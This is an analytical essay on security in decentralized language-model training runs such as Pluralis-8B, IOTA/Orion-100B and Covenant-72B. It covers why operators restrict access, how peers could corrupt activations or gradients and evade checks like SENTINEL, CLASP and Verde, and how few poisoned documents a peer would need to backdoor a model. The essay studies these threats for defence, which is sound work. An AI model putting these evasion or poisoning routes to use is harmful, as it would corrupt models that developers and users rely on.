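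Lu and colleagues argue that this method catches every attack, but they assume that the attacker controls only one stage and that the first and last stages are honest. If two neighbouring stages colluded, the second could choose not to report the first.

The method would also be hard to use in Agora, because it requires the duplicate layers to stay identical to the originals, while Agora lets the copies of a stage drift apart. Pluralis found this drift large enough to harm training. The loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps when one copy produced the activations and another calculated the gradients. A checker would have to accept some differences between copies, and attackers could keep their tampering within that margin.

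The extra load is another obstacle, since a volunteer in Pluralis-8B would have had to hold and run eight transformer blocks instead of four. Lu and colleagues accept that their method slows training but don't measure by how much. Dolatabadi and colleagues say such duplication takes up half of the available resources.

### Why a median can't repair activations

A median works on gradients because the peers are all estimating the same thing, the best change to a shared model. But activations depend on the input text, so two honest workers in the same stage should produce different ones when they process different text.

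Suppose three workers each process a different text (a recipe, a contract and a poem), and the same activation has the values +3, −2 and 0.5. If the trainers passed the median, 0.5, to the next stage for all three texts, they would erase the difference between the recipe and the contract. To make the values comparable, three workers would have to process the same text, which would triple the computation. Every open pipeline has this problem, including that of IOTA, another decentralized project.

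Taking a median of the workers' parameters in each stage could still limit direct tampering with the averages. But it wouldn't undo the effect of corrupted activations, because many honest workers might already have trained on them.

SENTINEL avoids duplicating work by looking for unusual activations. Trusted verifiers compare each worker's output with a running average of past outputs from its stage and flag large deviations. In one test, when Dolatabadi and colleagues used only the stage's current average, most of the flagged workers were honest, and the loss was 6.2, compared with 3.8 for normal SENTINEL. Past data helps because it shows how much honest outputs usually vary.

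The method works less well against subtle attacks. In a test with a four-billion-parameter model, it caught 69% of the attackers, although the final loss was only slightly higher than without an attack. It also depends on an honest majority in every stage, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. If there are p stages with d randomly assigned workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε when the number of hostile workers, b, satisfies

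b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

For five stages of 16 workers each and a probability of 95%, the limit is nine hostile workers out of 80, or 11%. The bound is cautious, so a run might survive more.

Pluralis-8B was well suited to a defence like SENTINEL, which needs a period with only honest workers to learn what normal output looks like. Pluralis was the only participant for the first 5,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues also designed SENTINEL's verifiers to run alongside trainers in this type of pipeline. Yet Avraham and colleagues, who include Dolatabadi, don't mention SENTINEL. The run finished without a reported attack, which is not evidence that Agora could have withstood one.

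### Who had the whole model

Avraham and colleagues say that under Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights". They hope contributors can share in a model's value if nobody can take a copy.

The claim holds for the volunteers. Each of their machines received only four of the 32 blocks, and the Authorizer chose which four. Someone with machines in all five body stages could have collected 20 blocks, but not the head or the tail.

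Pluralis ran workers in all seven stages and regularly saved their parameters, so it could have assembled the complete model at any time, and a regulator would have known whom to ask for it. Avraham and colleagues mention Unextractable Protocol Models, which are meant to stop anyone from extracting usable parameters from a node, but don't list them among the methods used in this run.

Pluralis could not make the claim true just by handing its stages to volunteers, because its reducers receive 5% of a stage's parameters in each averaging round and all of them over 400 steps. It would also have to divide the averaging among parties that don't share what they receive, and trust them with a role it had reserved for its own machines.

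## IOTA and Orion-100B, where an open run gave way to a closed one

Macrocosmos, another startup that splits models into pipeline stages, began with a more open design than Pluralis, which kept the critical roles for itself. In June 2025, Macrocosmos invited strangers to train a 15-billion-parameter model together, and the run collapsed almost at once, partly because of attacks. In 2026, it trained a 100-billion-parameter model for about two days on GPUs it had rented itself. This change is the clearest example of an operator restricting access after an attack, but Macrocosmos has published almost nothing about what the attackers did.

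### The safeguards at launch

Macrocosmos runs subnet 9 of Bittensor, the token network on which Covenant AI also built. From August 2024, participants competed to train complete models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the network paid only the winner. The company then replaced the contest with a single shared model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) described the new system just before its launch.

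Anyone could register a machine at any time. A central program called the orchestrator assigned each peer to a stage and decided when the peers in that stage should merge their parameters. Validators checked the peers' work in four steps:

1. A validator chose a peer at random, without telling it, and copied its parameters.
2. The validator repeated the peer's work until the next full synchronization, running the same data forwards and backwards through the same layers.
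3. It compared its activations with the peer's by cosine similarity, then compared its final parameters with those the peer had uploaded.
4. If they matched closely enough, the peer earned a fixed amount for each piece of work. This score expired after a set time, so the peer had to keep passing checks.

Gorbunov and colleagues had proposed much the same recomputation but required an exact match. According to Macrocosmos' launch instructions, *Subnet 9 Validating*, repeating one peer's work could take up to an hour, so an IOTA validator working without a break might check only 24 peers a day. A peer that failed lost its pay for that period, but neither launch document describes an immediate ban.

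The system checked merging separately. It cut a stage's parameters into one piece for each pair of peers, and both members of a pair averaged the same piece. Fifty peers form 1,225 pairs. If ten peers disappear, the stage loses only the 45 pieces assigned to pairs with both members missing, or 3.7%. Quinque and colleagues calculated that merging could survive the failure of up to 35% of peers.

The calculation covers only peers that disappear. If the same ten peers instead send false averages, another 400 pieces have one honest and one false version. The system can still identify the dishonest peers, because each disagrees with all 40 honest peers, while an honest peer disagrees with only ten. But two dishonest peers that share a piece can agree on a false version. Quinque and colleagues argue that peers can't collude because each knows only its own assignments, but colluders could tell each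 other their assignments.

A more basic problem is that this check shows only whether peers averaged correctly. If a peer uploads false parameters, both members of every pair will include them and get the same wrong average. The first version used a simple average, and Quinque and colleagues mention robust aggregation only as a possible extension.

They had designed another defence, CLASP, to find peers that corrupt activations. The orchestrator sends each piece of text along a random route through the stages and records the route and the final loss. A peer whose routes repeatedly end in a high loss is suspicious. Suppose there are five stages of five peers, the normal loss is 4.5, and one hostile peer raises the loss on its routes by 10%. That peer will average 4.95. Honest peers in other stages share a fifth of their routes with it, so they will average 4.59. Honest peers in its own stage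 never share a route with it, so they will average 4.5.

CLASP was not ready for the launch. Quinque and colleagues had tested it only in a simulation, which assumed that an attack raises the loss and that peers in different stages don't collude. Like Gauntlet, it relied on the loss, so it would probably have missed a backdoor.

### What is known about the failure

In *Orion-100B*, the company's report on its 2026 run, Cruz says the open system launched in early June 2025 with five stages and "fell over almost immediately". He blames a combination of overload and adversarial attacks, but doesn't say how many attackers there were, whether they wanted to sabotage the model or collect tokens for fake work, or which safeguard they got past.

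The two causes may have made each other worse. At launch, a single orchestrator directed the peers, which passed their activations through shared storage. If an overloaded system delivered data late or not at all, honest peers and the validators repeating their work could have ended up with different parameters. Attackers would then have been harder to distinguish from honest peers with incomplete data. This is only a guess from the design, and the system might have failed even without attackers.

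The company's publicity at the time doesn't help. Macrocosmos announced IOTA on 17 June as "Bittensor's biggest pretraining breakthrough", and on 26 June, in *Why IOTA is different*, it still called the system the world's first "trustless" pretraining protocol of its kind.

In July, the company reduced the model to 1.5 billion parameters and three stages. Cruz attributes this mainly to the larger system's complexity and the need to test changes faster. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the team ran more than 700 experiments on the small model, using almost 15 trillion tokens. It rebuilt all the software and made training about ten times as fast. Cruz calls these experiments "controlled" but doesn't say who supplied the machines, so it is unclear how far the company had closed the system by then.

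### Orion-100B on rented GPUs

For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos rented 48 Nvidia A100 GPUs from several providers in five US data centres. It divided the model into 16 stages, with one GPU per stage, and ran three copies of this pipeline. Although the machines communicated over the internet, no outsiders took part, so the run was closer to single-owner distributed training than to decentralized training.

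The main technical obstacle, as in Agora, was the size of the activations. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model. When Quinque and colleagues squeezed this list through a narrow layer between stages, the model learned much more slowly, mainly, they thought, because the layer interrupted the list's direct path through the model. Their solution kept part of that path open through the narrow layer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced 2,048 numbers to 32 and stored each in half the space, a 128-fold reduction. A later paper on the method, *ResBM* (2026), reported that this compression did not slow learning, but left models larger than its two-billion-parameter one to future work.

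Orion-100B compressed each transfer 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At the machines' median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, this reduces the upload time from about 1.3 to 0.02 seconds.

Cruz reports that the model trained about 65% as fast as it would have on GPUs in one place with fast links, and 82% as fast during the best six hours. These figures seem to leave out the 22 minutes the machines spent synchronizing after every 100 minutes or so of training. If they do, the run as a whole was about 53% as fast. Cruz expects that synchronizing a tenth as often would raise the share of time spent training from 82% to almost 98%, without harming the model.

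The run covered only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used for Covenant-72B. That is enough to show that the system can start training a model of this size, but not that it can produce a good one. Cruz describes the run as a test of viability and says the company stopped it because of the cost. At the lowest price he quotes, $1.25 per GPU per hour, two days of GPU rental would have cost about $2,900.

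He also says that, to the company's knowledge, it is the largest training run of its kind over the open internet. MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) reports a competing claim from a blockchain company, which says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile.

### What stayed open

Macrocosmos never entirely stopped accepting strangers. In November 2025, during the small-model experiments, it announced Train at Home, an app that lets people contribute their Macs to IOTA. According to The TAO Daily, anyone with a Mac could join from February 2026. Macrocosmos says that people without a cryptocurrency wallet can still train, but won't be paid.

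Cruz says that Train at Home uses the same technology as Orion-100B and could in theory train large models, but that in practice it needs more work before its speed and training quality are acceptable. Train at Home combines untrusted participants with mixed hardware, unreliable machines and consumer chips, so it is unclear from its limitations how much of the difficulty comes from attackers.

Outsiders also joined a somewhat larger run in June 2026, when Jacob Steeves, the Bittensor co-founder who had fallen out with Covenant AI, used IOTA to start training a three-billion-parameter model on 128 machines. The TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* reports that setup took five minutes and the target was 50 billion tokens. It says the machines belonged to 128 different people but doesn't explain how anyone verified this, and it was published before the run's outcome was known.

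The safeguards have changed since 2025. Macrocosmos' current guide for participants, *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, describes statistical tests that validators run on a peer's activations. They check whether the activations are consistent over time, resemble those of other peers in the same stage, and have the structure expected from real training. They also look for repetition that suggests faked work. The guide doesn't mention CLASP or repeating a peer's work. A run can automatically remove the peers with the lowest scores, or all those below a threshold, and Macrocosmos can remove a peer by hand or ban every machine belonging to one owner.

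These tests probably take less computation than repeating an hour of work, and cheating on several is harder than cheating on one. But validators now score only the forward pass, whereas in 2025 they also recomputed the gradients that peers send back. A peer could therefore produce correct activations and then return false gradients, the most damaging attack in the tests by Lu and colleagues, without lowering the score described in the guide. IOTA's software may check gradients in other ways, but the published description leaves a serious gap.

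### Whether attackers explain the retreat

Cruz lists four further steps for Orion: mixed hardware, machines that the provider can reclaim at short notice, untrusted participants, and consumer devices. He says that admitting untrusted participants would remove "the final centralized pillar of the system". There is no sign that Macrocosmos has taken this step at Orion's scale.

Macrocosmos now presents IOTA as a commercial product. Its website offers a software kit and a managed training service, and *The Case for Liquid Training* says the company will work with pilot customers in the second half of 2026. Macrocosmos has also published a log, described in its *Auditor Payout System*, that lets outsiders see why it bought or rejected each GPU for certain runs, but they still cannot decide which machines take part. A company that sells training on hardware it rents may also have less reason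 to admit strangers, even if it learns how to do so safely.

The order of events supports the vetting claim. Macrocosmos opened a large run, suffered attacks, and later chose its own machines when it tried a much larger model. It also treats untrusted participation as an unsolved problem, separate from mixed or unreliable hardware. An operator that already had an adequate defence would have less reason to postpone untrusted participation.

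Even so, the company gives other reasons for its decisions. Overload contributed to the original failure, and Cruz says the team chose Orion's configuration to balance cost and reliability. Home connections would also have been a problem, as they were for Pluralis. Quinque and colleagues gave 50 to 200 megabits per second as typical of the internet, and Orion's median upload speed was at least four times that.

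Macrocosmos is also the only source for the failure, and its account of its own work isn't always careful. In *The Case for Liquid Training*, it says Orion used "heterogeneous" hardware, although all 48 GPUs were the same model and Cruz lists mixed hardware as a future step. Cruz had some incentive to mention attackers, since an attack is less embarrassing than a system that couldn't handle its own traffic. But admitting to successful attacks hardly helps a company that had advertised a trustless system.

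The planned third step could separate these explanations. If Macrocosmos let strangers contribute data-centre GPUs with fast connections, it could compare the result with a run on rented GPUs of the same quality. Any extra loss or instability would be much easier to attribute to the participants rather than their equipment.

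## What the runs have in common and what made them restrict access

Between 2024 and 2026, more operators let strangers contribute work, but one party usually still selected the work, combined it or controlled admission.

| Protocol or run | Who could contribute | Whose work counted | Who checked or combined it | Who admitted and excluded peers | Attackers tested | Reported cost of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
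| 2021 protocol | Anyone, after probation | Peers that passed probation | Peers, with randomly chosen validators | Peers, on shared evidence | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 or 2 of 16 peers busy checking |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Approved contributors | All peers | Peers combined; nobody checked | Prime Intellect | None | None reported |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Anyone with suitable GPUs, to write answers | Workers whose answers passed | Trusted validators and training cluster | Prime Intellect | None | Workers slowed by about 1% |
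| Consilience (from 2025) | Approved participants | Participants whose results arrived | Peers confirmed arrival only | Nous Research | None | None reported |
| IOTA launch (2025) | Anyone | All peers in a stage | Validators checked a sample; pairs of peers merged | Open registration; Macrocosmos assigned the work | None; real attackers, number unknown | Up to an hour to check one peer |
| Covenant-72B (from 2025) | Anyone with eight B200 chips | At most 20 peers a round | One validator chose; peers averaged | Open registration; the validator excluded peers each round | None | None reported |
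| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Anyone with a 24-gigabyte GPU and a fast connection, for middle stages | All peers after 500 steps | Pluralis combined; nobody checked the work | Pluralis | None; only missing or late data | None reported |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos only | All machines | Macrocosmos | Macrocosmos | None | None reported |

Only the 2021 protocol gives all four permissions to the peers. Only its designers ran tests with a stated share of attackers, and those tests used small models. The operators of the later runs reported training speed in detail but rarely reported the overhead of checking, so their results don't show how much overhead is needed to admit strangers safely.

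Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency investment company, reviewed the field before the Pluralis-8B run. It described what Pluralis, Nous Research and Prime Intellect had built as "permissioned runs or prototypes", and named Templar (now Covenant AI) as the only project with an open network that paid participants. Pluralis has since let strangers contribute too.

### Testing the security explanation

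If the vetting claim is right about why operators restrict access, a better defence should lead them to open the roles they now reserve.

Some of the evidence fits the view that unsolved Byzantine tolerance led these runs to restrict access. Macrocosmos used rented machines for its next large model after attacks helped bring down IOTA. Nous Research limited Consilience to approved participants while it lacked a working method for verifying updates. Avraham and colleagues say that Pluralis's Authorizer checked newcomers' software to prevent malicious behaviour.

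Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an essay in favour of decentralized training, helps explain why checking tends to be centralized. People who earn money for training have an incentive to claim work they didn't do, and rounding differences between devices make it hard to catch them. Gensyn therefore thinks an open network needs a way to verify training "that does not rely on a single party". An operator without such a method has to appoint a trusted checker or do without checks. Ending payments wouldn't solve the problem, since some participants cheated even in SETI@home, an unpaid project that searched radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life.

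But better defences would have left many of the barriers in place. Galaxy Research puts the price of a top data-centre chip such as the B200 at $30,000 or more, so the eight that each Covenant-72B peer needed would cost at least $240,000 to buy. Participants could rent them instead, but at one point the run still had too few peers to reach the planned amount of text on the original schedule, so Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate constant for 13,500 local steps, or 450 rounds.

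Pluralis measured the effect of slow connections. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor to Pluralis-8B would need 113 to 186 megabits per second, depending on the precision of the numbers it sent. In their simulation of 16 contributors and four company machines, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds failed to deliver all their data at 200 megabits per second, even with long network delays. More rounds were incomplete at 50 and 100 megabits per second, although most of the data still arrived. Pluralis therefore has a good reason to turn away volunteers with slow connections, even if every volunteer is honest.

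A company could also have commercial reasons to keep some roles closed. If Pluralis also let strangers hold the first and last stages, someone with enough machines could copy the whole model, which would undermine the company's plan to share the model's value among contributors. Avraham and colleagues don't give this as a reason for reserving those stages, but it would apply even if every volunteer sent correct results.

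Comparing runs of different sizes can help separate these causes. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so each machine needs half as much bandwidth for the same amount of computation. Larger pipeline runs should therefore be easier to open if bandwidth is the main reason for excluding strangers, but not if security is, since attackers have no less reason to interfere with a larger model. Orion-100B was much larger than Pluralis-8B and entirely closed, which fits the security explanation. But it was one short run, and Macrocosmos also had cost and reliability to consider. The calculation also hasn't been tested above eight billion parameters, and very large models may need more stages, which adds delays.

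Operators' stated reasons probably understate the role of security, because a company that advertises permissionless training has little to gain from admitting that it fears its participants. But security is a much better explanation for why someone must check contributions than for who can contribute. A reliable way to verify updates might have opened Consilience, but it wouldn't have let a home connection do the averaging in Pluralis-8B or made eight B200s affordable. The vetting claim is therefore partly right about IOTA and probably about Consilience, but it is too strong as a general account of these runs.

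### Epoch AI's more optimistic judgment

Epoch AI, by contrast, judged in December 2025 that unreliable mixed hardware and problems of trust and coordination "won't ultimately impede training at scale". It spent most of its technical discussion on low bandwidth, the third extra difficulty it named for training over the internet.

This judgment has little support as it applies to attackers. Epoch AI's note cites SWARM, a method that reroutes work around failed or slow machines, and another system for managing mixed hardware. The article doesn't discuss how a run would detect a machine that stays connected but returns false but plausible results.

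The judgment may still be correct. Covenant-72B, which was in progress when the article appeared, later finished training with updates from strangers and one validator. A group of approved companies could also train a large model without solving the problem. In both cases, lack of trust wouldn't prevent a large run, but it would determine who held the important roles. Epoch AI's prediction is therefore compatible with the vetting claim, which is about who can take part in large runs.

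### Why a clean record proves little

IOTA is the only one of these runs with a report that sabotage ruined it. Whether this is evidence that the other runs could tolerate sabotage depends on how many people attempted it.

Suppose someone gives a protocol a 50% chance of withstanding a serious attack, and a protocol that can't withstand one would visibly fail if attacked. If there was only a 10% chance that anyone would attack the run, a clean result should raise their confidence to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. If there was an 80% chance of an attack, the same result should raise it to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%.

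Most of these runs probably faced little risk of a serious attack. Covenant AI paid peers for lowering the loss, so the easiest way to profit was to train well or to cheat without doing visible harm. Payments also attract cheats, and Gauntlet rejected work that appeared to be copied. This is some evidence that Covenant-72B could withstand people who wanted tokens for little work, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand people willing to lose money to damage the model.

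Attackers also had little to gain from compromising the finished models. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if people later use the model for something important, and much stronger models were available from other developers. A decentralized run that produced one of the best models in the world would give attackers far more reason to spend money and time, so its operators couldn't assume that the same defences would hold just because nobody had broken them before.

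A hidden attack might also have succeeded already. The calculation above assumes that a successful attack is visible, but a run with a backdoor can look exactly like a clean one. In that case, a result that looks clean does not change the 50%. Lidin and colleagues tested the chat version of Covenant-72B on 13 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. None was designed to find hidden behaviour, and the reports on the other runs do not describe any search for it either.

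Even when damage is visible, its cause can be hard to identify. Galaxy Research reports that Consilience's loss rose suddenly several times, although its participants were approved. Nous Research restored an earlier copy of the model and added a safeguard that skips steps with unusually high loss or unusually large gradients. Ordinary instability can cause such rises, but so could a saboteur, and restoring a saved copy repairs the damage without revealing the cause.

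Outsiders may not hear about attacks until much later. Macrocosmos, for example, was still promoting IOTA weeks after the run collapsed. A lack of reports from other companies is therefore weak evidence that nobody attacked them.

### What 250 poisoned documents show about peers

An October 2025 experiment suggests that planting a backdoor may take very little material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, describe it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text.

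Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

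Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data when they continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German. The same was true when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

If the result held at 72 billion parameters, which nobody has shown, one peer in Covenant-72B could have introduced all 250 poisoned documents. Each peer processed 192 text sequences in each of 30 local steps, or 5,760 per round, and the documents would fill about 4% of those. An attacker would then need far less poisoned data than the 0.1% used in earlier experiments. In a run of 1.1 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 1.1 billion tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

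Averaging the peers' updates doesn't necessarily give more protection than ordinary training. If one peer includes a poisoned sequence in a batch of 192, that sequence has a weight of 1/192 in the peer's step. With 17 peers contributing equally, the peer's update has a weight of 1/17 in the average, so the sequence's overall weight is 1/3,264. It would have the same weight in a conventional run that put all 3,264 sequences into one batch. This is only a first approximation, because each peer takes 30 steps on its own before the averaging.

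Those local steps are one reason the figure of 250 can't be applied directly to peers. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many arrived in the same batch. They suspect that the poison has to appear in enough separate training steps. Thirty local steps followed by one shared update may not count as thirty separate steps. An attacker could get round this by using one poisoned document in each of 250 rounds, which would have taken less than four days in Covenant-72B.

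Compression in Covenant-72B might also have removed a faint hidden pattern, or only delayed it, since peers carried most of what they left out into later updates. None of Souly and colleagues' experiments used this kind of compression.

A Byzantine peer also has more freedom than someone who can only plant documents. It can repeat the poisoned text as often as it likes, or directly compute an update designed to produce the hidden behaviour. It might need less than the equivalent of 250 documents, or more because Gauntlet sometimes excludes its updates. The experiment doesn't establish a safe number of attackers or a minimum for a successful attack.

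The backdoor might not last, either. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add. Writing gibberish is also simpler than a behaviour such as quietly inserting security flaws into computer code. A peer that stayed until the end could keep renewing its attack, but couldn't affect any later training the operator did alone.

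The experiment gives limited support to vetting because its imagined attacker publishes documents on the web and never joins the training run. A group of approved companies using the same web text would train on the same poisoned documents, as would a single company in its own data centre. Vetting helps only against the additional risk that a peer will insert its own text or falsify its update.

### Known members, a trusted checker or proof

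Operators that want to reduce this additional risk can admit only known members, rely on one trusted checker, or make peers prove each computation.

Restricting a run to known members uses almost no extra computation. It makes bans effective and gives members something to lose if they cheat, but it also excludes most volunteers. Excluding them may sacrifice little computing power as long as data-centre chips provide most of what is useful. INTELLECT-1's approved contributors supplied about twice as much computation as Pluralis-8B used, though the open Covenant-72B run used far more than either.

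Known members still need protection from one another, because an intruder could take over a member's machines or a faulty chip could send bad updates. The 2021 protocol could add this protection to vetting. It would suit such a group better than an open crowd, since 16 known organisations could meet the conditions of its main proofs if no more than one was faulty or malicious.

A trusted checker lets strangers contribute without requiring an honest majority, and checking can take little compute if the work is easy to check, as it was in INTELLECT-2. But everyone has to trust the checker, and the run may stop if the checker fails. The checker can also find only what it tests for, so a loss test can miss a backdoor.

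In principle, peers could remove the need for a single trusted checker by attaching a cryptographic proof to each computation, showing that they had run the right program on the right data. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Gensyn employees, estimates that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a model of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take more than three months.

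Verde uses a cheaper method called refereed delegation. At least two parties, called trainers, do the same job, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement:

1. The trainers send hashes of their final results. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, the trainers send hashes of the copies of the model that they saved during training. The referee finds the first interval in which the two histories separate.
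3. The trainers repeat that interval and save copies more often, until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one training step.
4. The trainers send hashes for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ and, if necessary, repeats only that one.

With 20 intervals at each level, a dispute over 8,000 steps narrows to 400 steps, then to 20, and then to one. The trainers repeat about 5% of the job, and the referee uses about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee always identifies the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, so Verde doesn't need an honest majority.

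This works only if the trainers' results match exactly. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that makes different graphics chips add numbers in the same order, so that rounding doesn't make honest trainers disagree. But the fixed order stops the chips from using some of their usual shortcuts. With RepOps, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 data-centre chip and 374% longer on a T4, an older, smaller chip. A light form of fine-tuning for an eight-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory.

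Doing the work twice doubles the computation. For the smaller model, that means 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3 times the normal computation on an A100, and about 9.5 times on a T4. The real overhead may be higher, because Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary software that also used 32-bit numbers, while large training runs commonly use fewer bits to save time. The published version of RepOps also worked on only one GPU at a time, so it couldn't have checked a Covenant-72B peer, which split the model across at least eight.

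An operator could reduce the total to 1.67 × 1.05, or about 1.75 times the normal computation on an A100, by having a second trainer repeat only a random 5% of the work. Most of the extra computation would then come from making all the work reproducible for checking. Known members with identical machines might avoid much of it, but an open run on mixed hardware could not.

Verde is also vulnerable to false identities. If a fifth of the peers are dishonest and the operator chooses two at random as trainers for each job, there is a 4% chance that both are dishonest and could agree on a false result. A third trainer reduces the chance to 0.8% but adds another full copy of the work. If the attacker registers enough identities to control 60% of the peers, the chance that all three trainers are dishonest rises to about 22%. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Verde needs trainers who are unlikely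 to collude, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows who they are.

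## How far open runs are from frontier compute

Even a run that withstands its attackers needs enough computation to produce a capable model. A model may count as capable if people find it useful, if it matches open models from a few years earlier, or if it competes with the best models of its day. Covenant-72B is comparable with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from 2023. Lidin and colleagues compared chat versions of the two, and Covenant-72B scored higher on a test of following instructions (64.7% against 40.7%) but lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks (55.0% against 63.2%). The governability claim is about the highest standard, frontier-class models.

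Computation is only a rough guide to that standard. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Leading companies also spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods. An open run could therefore match their computation and still produce a worse model.

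### Estimating the size of each run

The usual estimate of the computation in a pretraining run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four to calculate the gradient. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³, operations. The table compares the runs with Grok 4 (2025), for which Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

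| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience (version tested) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as much |
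| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as much |

The formula leaves out some of the work. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B, about a fifth more than the estimate.

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used the least computation. Parameters determine how much a model can learn, but the computation used also depends on how many tokens it trains on. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or two trillion for a model of this size. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports a speed of about 9,000 tokens per second, at which two trillion tokens would take about seven years.

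Estimates for the newest frontier models are harder to find. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate for one more year would put the largest run at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 5,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, though this is not an estimate for any particular model.

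Grok 4 is one of a growing number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI names Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data and projects around 30 by the start of 2027. Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much computation to reach that threshold.

### Whether fast growth can close the gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, decentralized training gains on it by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years, in 2031. At that rate, five and a half years is enough to close a gap of about 2,000-fold, but Epoch AI mentions a thousandfold gap elsewhere, which would take five years to close.

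Recent runs have grown more slowly. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024. Covenant-72B was announced in March 2026, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article by the blockchain-services company BlockEden.xyz. Computation rose eightfold in those 16 months, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the later runs, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, were both much smaller.

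BlockEden.xyz also describes plans for a trillion-parameter run on the same network. A conventional model of that size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training it at Covenant-72B's average speed would take more than 60 years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. It estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the computation would rise 64-fold. Exchanging updates while training continues could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation. Together, these would bring INTELLECT-1's training computation to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still a thirtieth of Grok 4's.

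The harder problem is getting enough hardware. Plenty exists outside the largest companies, but its owners need a reason to contribute it. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in the world, with less than 2% of them in the largest data centre. In a separate analysis, it judges that most AI computation probably doesn't go to frontier AI, although the leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years.

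To estimate how much they might contribute, Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what the previous generation of frontier models used. Covenant-72B's total compute over about 91 days implies an average speed one fortieth of Folding@home's peak. Epoch AI gives a much higher speed for Covenant AI's network, 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but at that speed the run would have taken only six days.

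The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. That equipment is specialised for Bitcoin, so the comparison is about how much people can be persuaded to invest in a network. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount could buy a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these cases, it concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large as they are now and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation.

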